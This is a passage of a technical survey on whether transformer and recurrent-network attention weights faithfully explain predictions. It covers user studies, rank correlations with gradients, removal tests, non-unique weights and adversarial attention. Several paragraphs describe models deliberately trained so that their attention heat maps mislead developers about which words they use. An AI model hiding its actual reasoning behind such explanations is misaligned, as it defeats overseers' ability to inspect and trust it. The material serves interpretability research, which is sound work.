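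The title claims more than the experiment can support. The model was VGG-16, a convolutional network with no attention weights, and the "attention" maps came from methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME, which estimate the importance of image regions from gradients or by altering the image. Akula and Zhu took the match with feature importance from earlier work on image classification rather than measuring it, and they report the comparison of trust and reliance without scores. The study is evidence that heat maps of important regions may not help people anticipate a model's mistakes, but it provides no direct evidence about attention weights or their entropy.

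Studies with real attention weights found much the same. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether a transformer would answer questions about images correctly. Participants were right 57.18% of the time without attention maps and 56.87% with them. They tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the image, but the maps highlighted it almost equally well when the model was wrong. The maps' average correlation with where people had looked was 0.32 for correct answers and 0.31 for incorrect ones. In one case, the model correctly attended to the truck but called a dump truck a pickup.

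*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether 280 crowd workers could predict the answers of an older model that answers questions about images. Workers who had received feedback on 50 of the model's answers then predicted its exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for those without feedback. Attention maps made no significant difference, with or without the feedback. People can evidently learn to predict a model by watching what it does, without seeing its internal workings.

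People's opinions of attention maps also depend on how the maps look. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each classified 200 article abstracts with words highlighted according to a transformer's attention weights. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the highlights' helpfulness 2.58 out of 5 when the weights were shown as background shading, but 1.75 when they were shown as bars under the words. They rated the model's predicted probability above 4 throughout. Five people is a small sample, and Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

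The most favorable evidence comes from *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020), which treats explanation as communication. An explainer passes on part of the input, and a layperson, either a human or another model, has to infer the classifier's decision from it. Attention-based explainers did better than those based on gradients or on removing words, and versions with sparse attention also worked well. Success requires only that the selected words convey the decision, not the reason for it. In the example of the biased classifier, a layperson who received "wonderful" would always infer the decision correctly.

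## Whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance

Premise 2 of the argument from low entropy is that the attention weight at a position measures how much the input token there matters to the output. Researchers have tested this by comparing attention weights with other measures of importance, and by removing the parts of a text with the most weight to see whether the model changes its answer. The best-known experiments used recurrent networks with only one or two attention layers, where the premise should be more likely to hold than in a transformer with hundreds of heads.

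### Gradients, leave-one-out scores and rank correlation

Gradient importance measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a token's vector. Leave-one-out importance measures how much the output changes when the token is missing altogether. If *f* is the model's output, *x_i* is the vector of token *i* and *x*₋ᵢ is the text without that token, the two scores are

$$\text{gradient}_i=\lVert\nabla_{x_i}f(x)\rVert\qquad\qquad\text{leave-one-out}_i=|f(x)-f(x_{-i})|$$

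The gradients for all tokens take one run of the model and one backward pass. Leave-one-out scores take an extra run for each token.

These scores and attention weights have different scales, so researchers usually compare rankings. To compute Kendall's τ, they count the pairs of tokens that are in the same order in both rankings, subtract the number of pairs in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

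The scores below are invented, for the text "dull plot superb acting".

| Token | Attention weight | Leave-one-out | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| plot | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| superb | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| acting | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Attention and leave-one-out disagree on only one of the six pairs ("dull" and "acting"), so τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Attention and the gradient disagree on three, so τ is 0. The gradient and leave-one-out disagree on two, so τ is 0.33.

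### Correlations in recurrent and simpler models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, made this comparison on classification, question answering and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Their main model was a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and then computes one attention distribution over the words. For contrast, they trained a simpler "average" encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately before the attention step and outputs a weighted average of the resulting vectors.

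The table shows the mean τ between attention weights and each measure of importance for some of the tasks. Where an entry is a range, it spans the means for different classes.

| Task | Gradient, recurrent | Gradient, average | Leave-one-out, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
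| Type of anemia, from hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions that require two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Natural language inference | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Across all tasks, the mean correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent model and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the average model. On the hospital records, every correlation was statistically significant, but those texts average about 2,000 words, and at that length even a weak correlation is significant.

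The likely reason for the gap is that a recurrent network mixes words before the attention step. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. If *h_s* is the vector at position *s* and *a_s* is its weight, the gradient for word *t* then depends on

$$\sum_s a_s\,\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

In the average model, *h_s* depends only on word *s*, so the sum reduces to the term for *s* = *t*, and the gradient is directly proportional to the weight on the word. Some of the high correlation therefore follows from the model's structure. In the recurrent model, every word can affect every *h_s*, so a word can affect the output through the weight on other positions, as the reviewer's name did in the biased classifier of the previous section. The average model's proportionality can't be the whole explanation, because its attention also correlated better than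 the recurrent model's with leave-one-out scores, by about 0.375, and those scores are computed without holding the weights fixed.

Transformers resemble the recurrent model in this respect, since their layers repeatedly mix information between positions. Jain and Wallace also searched for very different attention distributions that leave the prediction nearly unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed this experiment the same year.

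Kendall's τ is a poor test of the argument from *low entropy*, however. It counts all pairs of words equally. The film reviews average 179 words, and if two words in a review of that length hold nearly all the attention, about 98% of the pairs include neither of them. In that case, τ mostly measures whether the two methods agree about words that a reader of the heat map would ignore. It also uses only the order of the weights, so a sharply peaked distribution and a nearly flat one with the same order get the same τ.

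Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise, and that attention might still agree with the other measures on the top few words. They reply that noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. That correlation was generally higher than either measure's correlation with attention, by 0.2 or more on average, except in natural language inference. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but this comparison doesn't show whether attention agrees with the other measures on the top few words.

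### Removing the most-attended item

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) directly tested whether the vectors with the highest attention weights are the most important of those the attention layer receives. This is a weaker claim than that attention weights identify the important input words, because weights that fail to identify the important vectors are unlikely to identify the important words.

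Their main model classifies a document by computing attention over the words of each sentence and then over the sentences. They set the largest weight in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classification changed. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. The last column of the table is for models without an encoder, which don't mix the vectors of neighboring words or sentences before attention.

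| Dataset | Sentences per document | Decision changed, top item removed | Decision changed, random item removed | Top item removed, no encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions (10 topics) | 6.2 | 9.2% | 1.8% | 20.7% |
| IMDB reviews (10 ratings) | 16.2 | 14.4% | 3.6% | 41.4% |
| Amazon reviews (5 ratings) | 4.3 | 10.3% | 5.4% | 39.6% |
| Yelp reviews (5 ratings) | 7.0 | 10.4% | 3.4% | 26.4% |

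The item with the highest attention weight clearly matters more than a random one. But in the recurrent models, removing it left the decision unchanged in 86–91% of cases, even though most documents have only a few sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often each contain enough evidence for the decision. If three sentences of a question are about sports, the model can still classify it as "Sports" after any one of them is removed.

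Rescaling makes this more likely. If three sentences have weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, removing the first rescales the others to 0.60 and 0.40, so two sentences that had almost no influence now determine the result. If they favor the same class as the first, the decision doesn't change. The first sentence may still have influenced the original output, but the decision didn't depend on it, even though the heat map gives it most of the weight.

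Very low entropy may make the top attention weight a better guide to importance, at least for the vectors that enter the attention layer. Serrano and Smith compared the effect of removing the item with the most weight to that of removing a random item, and plotted the difference in effect against the difference in weight. When the random item had the larger effect, the two weights were usually close. Even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4, the effects often hardly differed. The difference in effect rose noticeably only at larger gaps, which occur when one item holds most of the weight and entropy is therefore low.

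Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should achieve this with few removals. They tried four orders:

- random
- largest attention weight first
- largest gradient first, using the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight
- largest product of gradient and attention weight first

The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order, but it often needed many more than the gradient order. Sixteen models had a recurrent or convolutional encoder (a convolutional encoder mixes each word only with its near neighbors). In ten of them, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for over half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient order did better at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the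 gradient order or better.

In 14 of the 24 models, removing the item with the largest gradient changed the decision less often than removing the item with the largest attention weight, so the gradient's advantage did not come from the first removal. Ranking items by the product of gradient and attention weight gave a better first item than attention alone in every model, and was usually the most efficient order overall. Attention weights therefore contain some information about importance, but they work better when combined with a measure of how the model uses each item.

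Low attention entropy can mislead readers about how many words a decision depends on. Softmax typically produces a few large weights and many tiny ones, so the heat map suggests a short explanation. But in many of the models that attend to all the words of a document at once, Serrano and Smith had to remove a large fraction of the words, including many with tiny weights, before the decision changed. The decision therefore depended at least partly on words other than the few with large weights.

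All of these models classify text. Serrano and Smith note that checking whether the decision changes would be too crude a test for translation or text generation, where nearly any removal can change some word of the output. They also note that multi-head attention may behave differently.

### Gradients and removals as a standard

Low agreement with gradients counts against attention only if gradients measure importance correctly, and Jain and Wallace say they don't treat either measure as ground truth. Both measures have known weaknesses, which a small invented model shows. The model adds 4 to a score *s* for each of the words "wonderful" and "superb" in its input, then converts the score into a probability of "positive" using 1/(1 + *e*^−s). With both words, the score is 8 and the probability is 0.9997. Removing one word lowers the probability to 0.982, and removing both lowers it to 0.5.

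- The gradient for each word is only 0.001, because the probability is nearly at its maximum and a tiny change barely moves it.
- The leave-one-out score is 0.018, because either word is nearly enough by itself.
- Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient while the input changes gradually from a baseline to the actual text, gives each word 0.25 if the baseline has neither word. The two scores add up to the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9997.

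All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes many reported disagreements between importance methods as unsurprising, because the methods compute different quantities. It recommends checking that two methods use the same output, units of text and baseline before treating a difference between them as a real conflict.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) reports that for most pairs of methods, agreement on the most important words increases as more words are compared. Attention that disagrees with another method on the top two words might therefore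 agree with it more on the top ten.

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) repeated the correlation experiment with five newer importance methods, including integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on many altered versions of a text. They tested DistilBERT, a small transformer, and a recurrent network like Jain and Wallace's on five datasets.

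| Mean Kendall's τ | Recurrent network | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Between importance methods | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Between attention and importance methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

For the recurrent network, attention agreed with the other methods less than they agreed with each other, as in 2019. For the transformer, attention agreed with the other methods slightly more than they agreed with each other. Neely and colleagues combined DistilBERT's attention weights across layers instead of using one layer's raw weights. By the logic of the 2019 experiment, nearly every method would be unfaithful to the transformer. Neely and colleagues conclude instead that rank correlation does not measure the quality of an explanation unless the true ranking is known. They also mention Meister and colleagues' finding that sparser attention agreed less with the importance methods, which is a difficulty for the argument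 from low entropy.

Neely and colleagues also tested what happens when the learned attention weights are replaced with equal ones. The recurrent network's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on every dataset, while DistilBERT lost 18 points on one of them. Since the recurrent network barely needs its learned weights, they are unlikely to be a good guide to its decisions. Attention has a larger role in a transformer, so the 2019 correlations from recurrent networks are weak evidence about transformers in either direction.

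### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, observed that the goal in most papers on attention as explanation is to find which input tokens were most relevant to a prediction. They also observed that the explanation is usually meant for a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. They asked why anyone would use attention for this purpose when other methods are designed for it.

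One argument against using attention to measure importance is that other methods usually cover the whole computation, from the input vectors to the output. An attention weight covers only one step, and the vectors at that step may already contain information from other words. Attention isn't much more convenient either, since a developer can compute gradients with one line of code and one backward pass. Researchers who judge attention by how well it matches gradients could use the gradients instead.

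Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that the alternatives to attention also have limits. They distinguish sensitivity, which the plain gradient measures, from saliency, which is how much a word actually contributed. Multiplying the gradient by the word's vector, or using integrated gradients, measures saliency. They also warn that removing words produces text unlike the training data, which can distort the results, and that importance scores explain a decision only in a narrow sense.

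Their argument shows that gradients are designed for the task, but not that they do it better than attention in a given model. Showing that would require a test that favors neither method.

### Random baselines in newer language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, propose such a test. They keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, remove or replace the rest, and measure how much of the model's original prediction survives:

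$$\text{retention}=\frac{s_{\text{kept}}-s_{\text{empty}}}{s_{\text{full}}-s_{\text{empty}}}$$

Here *s* is the model's score for its original answer when the input is the kept tokens, no text or the full text. In their example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. The score is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" and 0.50 with no text, so the retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79.

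That number means little by itself, because other tokens might have retention just as high. Basu and Chakraborty therefore draw 50 random token sets of the same size and compute the retention of each. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. In the example, it beats 46 of 50, a win rate of 92%. An explanation no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50%.

One way to remove text is deletion, which drops the other tokens and leaves a short, unnatural text. The second is retrieval infill, which replaces them with tokens from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out tokens that reveal the label. Infill preserves the length but adds irrelevant material. With infill, the same explanation of the same review has a retention of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

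They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using attention weights averaged over all layers and heads. The table gives win rates averaged over the seven models.

| Dataset | Attention, deletion | Gradient, deletion | Attention, infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 57% | 47% | 53% |
| Long film reviews | 69% | 65% | 74% |
| Natural language inference | 73% | 59% | 66% |
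| News topics | 56% | 49% | 54% |

With deletion, attention had a higher win rate than the gradient in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Gradient explanations did worse than chance in 14 of the 28, and attention explanations in 4. In several short reviews, the gradient ranked the word "a" highest and ignored the adjectives. These results weaken Bastings and Filippova's recommendation, at least if a developer follows it by using a simple gradient. Basu and Chakraborty left out integrated gradients for the larger models because it needs too much memory, so the better-designed methods remain untested on those models.

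The ranking doesn't always hold. In BERT, the gradient beat random tokens by a statistically significant margin in 57% of long film reviews, while attention did so in 33%. Attention's win rate also varied with the wording of the prompt, ranging from 43% to 73% across five prompts for GPT-2 on short reviews.

The results for attention also fall far short of confirming premise 2 in general. On short reviews and news topics, attention's average win rate is only slightly above chance. Changing how text is removed can also reverse the result. For Llama 3.2 on natural language inference, attention's win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with infill, while the gradient's stayed at about 84%. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, attention's win rate was about 77% with both methods, which is much stronger evidence that its attention identified useful tokens.

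Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations that match human judgment are more faithful. For natural language inference, they correlated the win rate with the overlap between the highlighted tokens and the tokens human annotators had marked. In three models, with 351 to 493 examples per comparison, the correlations were all below 0.04 in absolute value. A weak relationship is still possible, since a correlation below 0.14 could easily go undetected in samples of this size. But a heat map that highlights the words a person would choose appears to be weak evidence of faithfulness.

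Entropy can distort some tests of this kind. One common test keeps each token with a probability equal to its importance score, so a method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this alone can make a method look more faithful. If a researcher rescales attention weights so that the largest is 1, a diffuse distribution will keep many tokens and a peaked one very few. Huang and Chan correct for this by adjusting every method's scores until all methods keep the same expected share of the text. They also propose an importance method that combines gradients with attention, much like Serrano and Smith's product. It replaces the softmax weights with a flatter version because they consider the originals too peaked.

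Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, offer the best evidence that attention weights can indicate importance in a modern language model. The average weight across all heads was a good predictor of the effect of removing text for some models and a poor one for others, such as Phi-3.5-mini. So they multiplied each head's weights by its own coefficient and added up the results. They took 2,000 examples, hid random parts of each text 32 times, and fitted the coefficients to the changes in the model's output.

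On new texts, these combined weights predicted the effects of removal better than gradients did, and about as well as methods that need many removals for every text. In one example, the model answered a question about an American football game by listing field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. The head with the highest coefficient attended to words in the article that seem highly relevant to that answer, while the head with the coefficient closest to zero attended to seemingly unrelated words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used removals both to fit their method and to judge it, so it is faithful only in the sense that it predicts the effects of removal. Still, it shows that some heads' weights track importance. The coefficients that identify these heads come from 64,000 runs of the model with parts of the text hidden, not from the heads' entropy.

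## Whether different attention weights can give the same prediction

A model can often reach the same output with very different attention weights. This is a separate objection to treating the weights as measures of each word's importance, because it doesn't rely on gradients or leave-one-out scores. In Jain and Wallace's example, a model gave "waste" a large weight in a negative film review and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. When they replaced the weights with others that emphasized "was", the prediction was still 0.01.

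The argument that attention weights don't explain a prediction has two premises. The first is that if they did explain it, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. The second is that very different weights often lead to the same prediction. Researchers can test the second premise with mathematics and experiments, but whether to accept the first depends on what one expects of an explanation.

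### Equal outputs from unequal weights

Suppose a head attends to three positions, and each value vector is a single number: 1, 2 and 3.

| Attention weights | Output | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 2 | 0.69 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2 | 1.10 |

The rest of the model receives the number 2 in every case, so its prediction is the same. The first two distributions put weight on entirely different positions, and entropy ranges from its minimum to its maximum without affecting the output. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but the nonzero weights (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) also give 2, with entropies of 0.11 and 0.78.

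The example works because adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights changes neither their sum nor the output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, generalized this to heads of any size. Let *v_j* be the value vector at position *j*, with *d_v* entries, and let *u_j* be the change in the weight there. The output stays the same, and the weights still sum to 1, if

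$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}u_j v_j=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{j=1}^{n}u_j=0$$

This is a system of *d_v* + 1 equations in *n* unknowns. The solutions form a null space with at least *n* − *d_v* − 1 independent directions whenever that number is positive. In the example, this number is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so every head has alternative weights once the text reaches 66 tokens, and at 512 tokens there are at least 447 independent ways to change them. A shorter text can also have alternatives if some of its value vectors are redundant. In a model with causal masking, *n* counts only the positions that the query can attend to.

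The number of directions doesn't show how far the weights can move. No weight can be negative, so the weights can move in a given direction only until one of them reaches zero. Brunner and colleagues note that this can leave very little room when nearly all the weight is on one position. For instance, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) give an output of 1.03, and the only other weights that give the same output lie between (0.97, 0.03, 0) and (0.985, 0, 0.015). All of them have nearly the same heat map.

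The weights (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) are just as focused but can change much more without changing the output, because the value 2 is an average of 1 and 3, while 1 is not an average of 2 and 3. In general, if all the weight is on one value vector, other weights can give the same output only if that vector is a weighted average of the others. This is probably less common when value vectors have 64 entries than when they have one. Low entropy may therefore make the weights of a single head closer to unique, but this also depends on the value vectors, which entropy doesn't measure.

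### Weights that a head could actually produce

An alternative set of weights may satisfy both equations and still be impossible for the head to compute. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the weights have to come from queries and keys. If these have 64 entries each, the table of scores for all pairs of positions has a rank of at most 64, meaning that at most 64 of its rows are linearly independent.

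Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on film reviews and sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they used Brunner and colleagues' method to construct 1,000 alternative sets of weights, then worked backward to the scores that would produce them. The scores always had a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of these sets. This does not prove that the original weights are unique, because randomly chosen alternatives are unlikely to have low-rank scores even if suitable alternatives exist. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are "more identifiable" than researchers had thought, but still not guaranteed to be unique.

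They also changed the architecture to remove the problem. In their version, each value vector has 512 entries instead of 64, and the model adds the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. This eliminated the alternative weights for texts of up to about 380 tokens. With keys of 64 entries, the new design classified 87.7% of film reviews correctly, compared with 80.3% for the standard design, so unique weights don't necessarily make a classifier worse.

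Another approach keeps the model and subtracts the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues call what remains "effective attention". In BERT, it was identical to ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as texts got longer. In the middle layers, ordinary attention peaked on the marker that separates sentences, but effective attention did not, which suggests that the peak had no effect on the heads' output. Effective attention weights can be negative, however, and need not sum to 1.

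*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes a version that does sum to 1. In the three-position example, it turns both (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The result is unique, but the first set of weights goes from the lowest possible entropy to the highest. The paper describes the new weights as a probability distribution, but they can be negative, which leaves their entropy undefined. For example, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) becomes about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

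### Shuffled and adversarial attention

The null-space result concerns one head whose output stays exactly the same. Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights left a trained model's final prediction nearly unchanged, which is a looser condition. They used the recurrent classifiers and question-answering models whose attention they had compared with gradients, and replaced only the attention weights in each test.

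In the first experiment, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was 0.006 for the review with "waste". The output also changed little for many other texts, even when one word had originally held a large share of the weight. Shuffling doesn't change entropy, so in these cases equally focused attention on different words would have led to almost the same prediction.

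In the second experiment, they searched for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the original ones, that changed the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can be written in terms of entropy:

$$\text{JSD}(a,b)=H\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)-\frac{H(a)+H(b)}{2}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two attention distributions is 0 if they are identical and log 2, or about 0.69, if no position has weight in both. For many texts, the search for alternative weights that give nearly the same prediction found weights whose divergence from the original was close to this maximum.

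If peaked attention identified the words responsible for a prediction, it should have been much harder to replace than diffuse attention. Jain and Wallace tested this by comparing the largest original weight with how far the alternative weights diverged from the originals. Peaked attention was only slightly harder to replace. Every dataset had many texts in which one word held a large weight, yet very different weights gave effectively the same output. The comparison uses the largest weight instead of entropy, but it is still direct evidence against treating focused attention as a sign that the heat map can be trusted.

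This is compatible with the finding that a very focused head can have little room for alternatives, because Brunner and colleagues require the head's whole output vector to stay the same, while Jain and Wallace only require a similar final probability. A classifier reduces the vector to one score, and when the prediction is confident, that score can change a lot while the probability barely changes. If the original probability is 0.01, a tolerance of 0.01 allows any probability below 0.02, which with the usual conversion from score to probability means any score below about −3.9.

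The exception was the task of recognizing diabetes from hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the output considerably, and the search found only alternative weights that were fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those records are strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction fails if the model doesn't attend to them. For records without diabetes, very different weights again gave the same result. Attention also did better on these tests in their simpler average model.

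### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

The main weakness of these experiments is that the model never produced the alternative weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, object that nobody would have relied on such weights as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, add that the attention layer is trained together with the rest of the model, so replacing its output breaks the connection that was supposed to make attention informative. The search also has a lot of freedom, because it can adjust 179 weights for an average long film review, has to preserve only one output, and starts over for each review.

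Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using recurrent classifiers like Jain and Wallace's. The table shows F1 scores for four datasets. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found, and runs from 0 to 1. The "simple model" processes each word without any information about its neighbors.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Type of anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
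|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple, weights from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

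Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained the recurrent model with equal weights on all words. On two news datasets, this lowered the score by less than 0.01. They dropped both datasets from the later tests because, they argued, attention can't explain a decision for which the model doesn't need it. By the same reasoning, Jain and Wallace's results on those datasets are weak evidence about attention in general. Learned weights clearly helped with the hospital records, and the short reviews were a borderline case. Equal weights have the highest possible entropy, so these scores also show that some classifiers perform almost as well when their attention has no focus.

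**Random seeds.** They then trained eight more models that differed from the original only in their random starting values, to see how much ordinary retraining changes the attention weights. If it changes them a lot, a large adversarial change is less impressive. On short reviews, the weights stayed fairly similar. On records of patients without diabetes, the weights differed widely between training runs, so the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there may be no more extreme than the differences between ordinary models.

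**Frozen weights in a simpler model.** For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights that the recurrent model had computed for each text and used them, unchanged, in the simple model. On all four datasets, the simple model scored higher with these weights than with equal weights or weights it had learned itself. They conclude that the weights contain information about which words matter, and that this information is useful beyond the original model.

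This is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they faithfully explain the recurrent model's decision. Weights can be high for words that are useful for the task even if the model relied partly on something else. The recurrent model had also processed the whole text before it computed the weights, so they could pass on some of the information it had already extracted from the context.

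**Adversarial training.** The last test addresses the objection that the model never produced the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the original's outputs while attending differently. For each text, training minimized

$$\text{difference in output}-\lambda\,\text{KL}(a_{\text{new}}\,\|\,a_{\text{original}})$$

where KL is another measure of the difference between two distributions, and a larger λ rewards more unusual attention. The same parameters have to work for every text, so the model can't choose its weights separately for each one. For each dataset, the table shows the best-scoring model with an average divergence above 0.4.

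| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversarial | Average change in output | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.41 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.48 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.51 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.41 |

So models can have substantially different attention and predict equally well. But near the maximum divergence of 0.69, the score for diabetes fell to about 0.64, and the score on long reviews fell to 0.888 while the average change in output rose to 0.038. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate, but much less so than Jain and Wallace's separate search for each text had suggested. In a review that praised "brilliant and moving performances", that search moved all the weight to a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words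 more than 0.1 each.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also built the adversarial weights into the simple model. On both kinds of film review, the model did much worse with them than with equal weights (last row of the first table). Anemia was the exception, and there the adversarial weights had stayed closer to the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter take the poor scores as evidence that the original weights captured something the adversarial ones did not, and so that the two aren't equally good explanations.

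The same scores can also support the opposite view. With the setting used for this test, the adversarial model itself scored 0.905 on long reviews, as high as the original. It evidently had the information it needed, but its attention weights were a poor guide to which words were useful. A developer who had only this model and its heat maps would get accurate predictions but misleading explanations. Pruthi and colleagues likewise trained models to give little attention weight to words the models still used.

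These models show that good predictions don't guarantee informative attention, but both teams deliberately rewarded unusual attention, so the results don't show that ordinary training produces such models. Wiegreffe and Pinter consider the case against attention unproved because even a fully trained adversary's weights did poorly in the simple model. They concede, however, that their results should worry anyone who looks to attention for the one true, faithful account of how a model connects its input to its output.

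### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject, for some purposes, the premise that an explanation must be unique. They argue that people use attention as one possible explanation, and that the existence of another doesn't make it false or meaningless. This argument is most convincing if an explanation only has to be plausible. They agree that uniqueness is a meaningful requirement if the explanation has to identify which words were responsible for the prediction.

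Naim and Asher give a reason for requiring very different attention weights to give different predictions. A faithful explanation should support the counterfactual claim that the prediction would have been different if the explaining factor had been different. That claim is false for the weights if very different weights give the same output. Naim and Asher allow for small variations, since computers round numbers anyway, and describe a case in which large ones may be harmless. That case is redundancy, which Serrano and Smith had suggested. If several passages of a film review are each enough for a positive classification, any of them is a good reason for it.

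Jain and Wallace acknowledge this possibility. They would prefer the model to highlight all plausible reasons, but accept that others may be satisfied with one sufficient reason.

Redundant evidence can't explain every case, since "was" is not a reason to classify a review as negative. More likely, the vector at "was" already contained information from other words, perhaps including "waste", so moving the weight there retrieved much of the same information. "Waste" could still be responsible for the prediction, but the attention weights wouldn't show it. To find out, a researcher would have to change the word in the input, because changing the weights doesn't change what the vectors contain.

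Attention weights can also be an accurate record of one step without being the only weights that give the same output. A head with weights (0, 1, 0) did take its information from the second position, even if (0.5, 0, 0.5) would have given the same output. But the example rules out the further claim that the output depended on that choice. This is a particular problem for the argument from low entropy, because if a head can go from fully focused to fully diffuse without changing its output, then the prediction didn't depend on the focus.

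### Different models that solve the same task

Comparing separately trained models avoids the problem of artificial weights, because each model computes its own weights. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using a task that people understand completely. They trained small transformers on a Dyck language, which consists of sequences of balanced brackets such as "[()]". After "[()", the only closing bracket that can come next is "]", because the square bracket is still open. The obvious method is to track the open brackets and look up the most recent one, so one might expect an attention head to put its weight on that bracket.

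Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, using two bracket types. All the models predicted the closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time, but their attention patterns varied with the random starting values, the learning rate and the way the model encoded positions. Across 40 training runs compared on one sequence, the sum of squared differences between two runs' attention weights averaged 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. It was only 0.24 in a version with a heavily restricted first layer, so a model's design can make its attention much more consistent.

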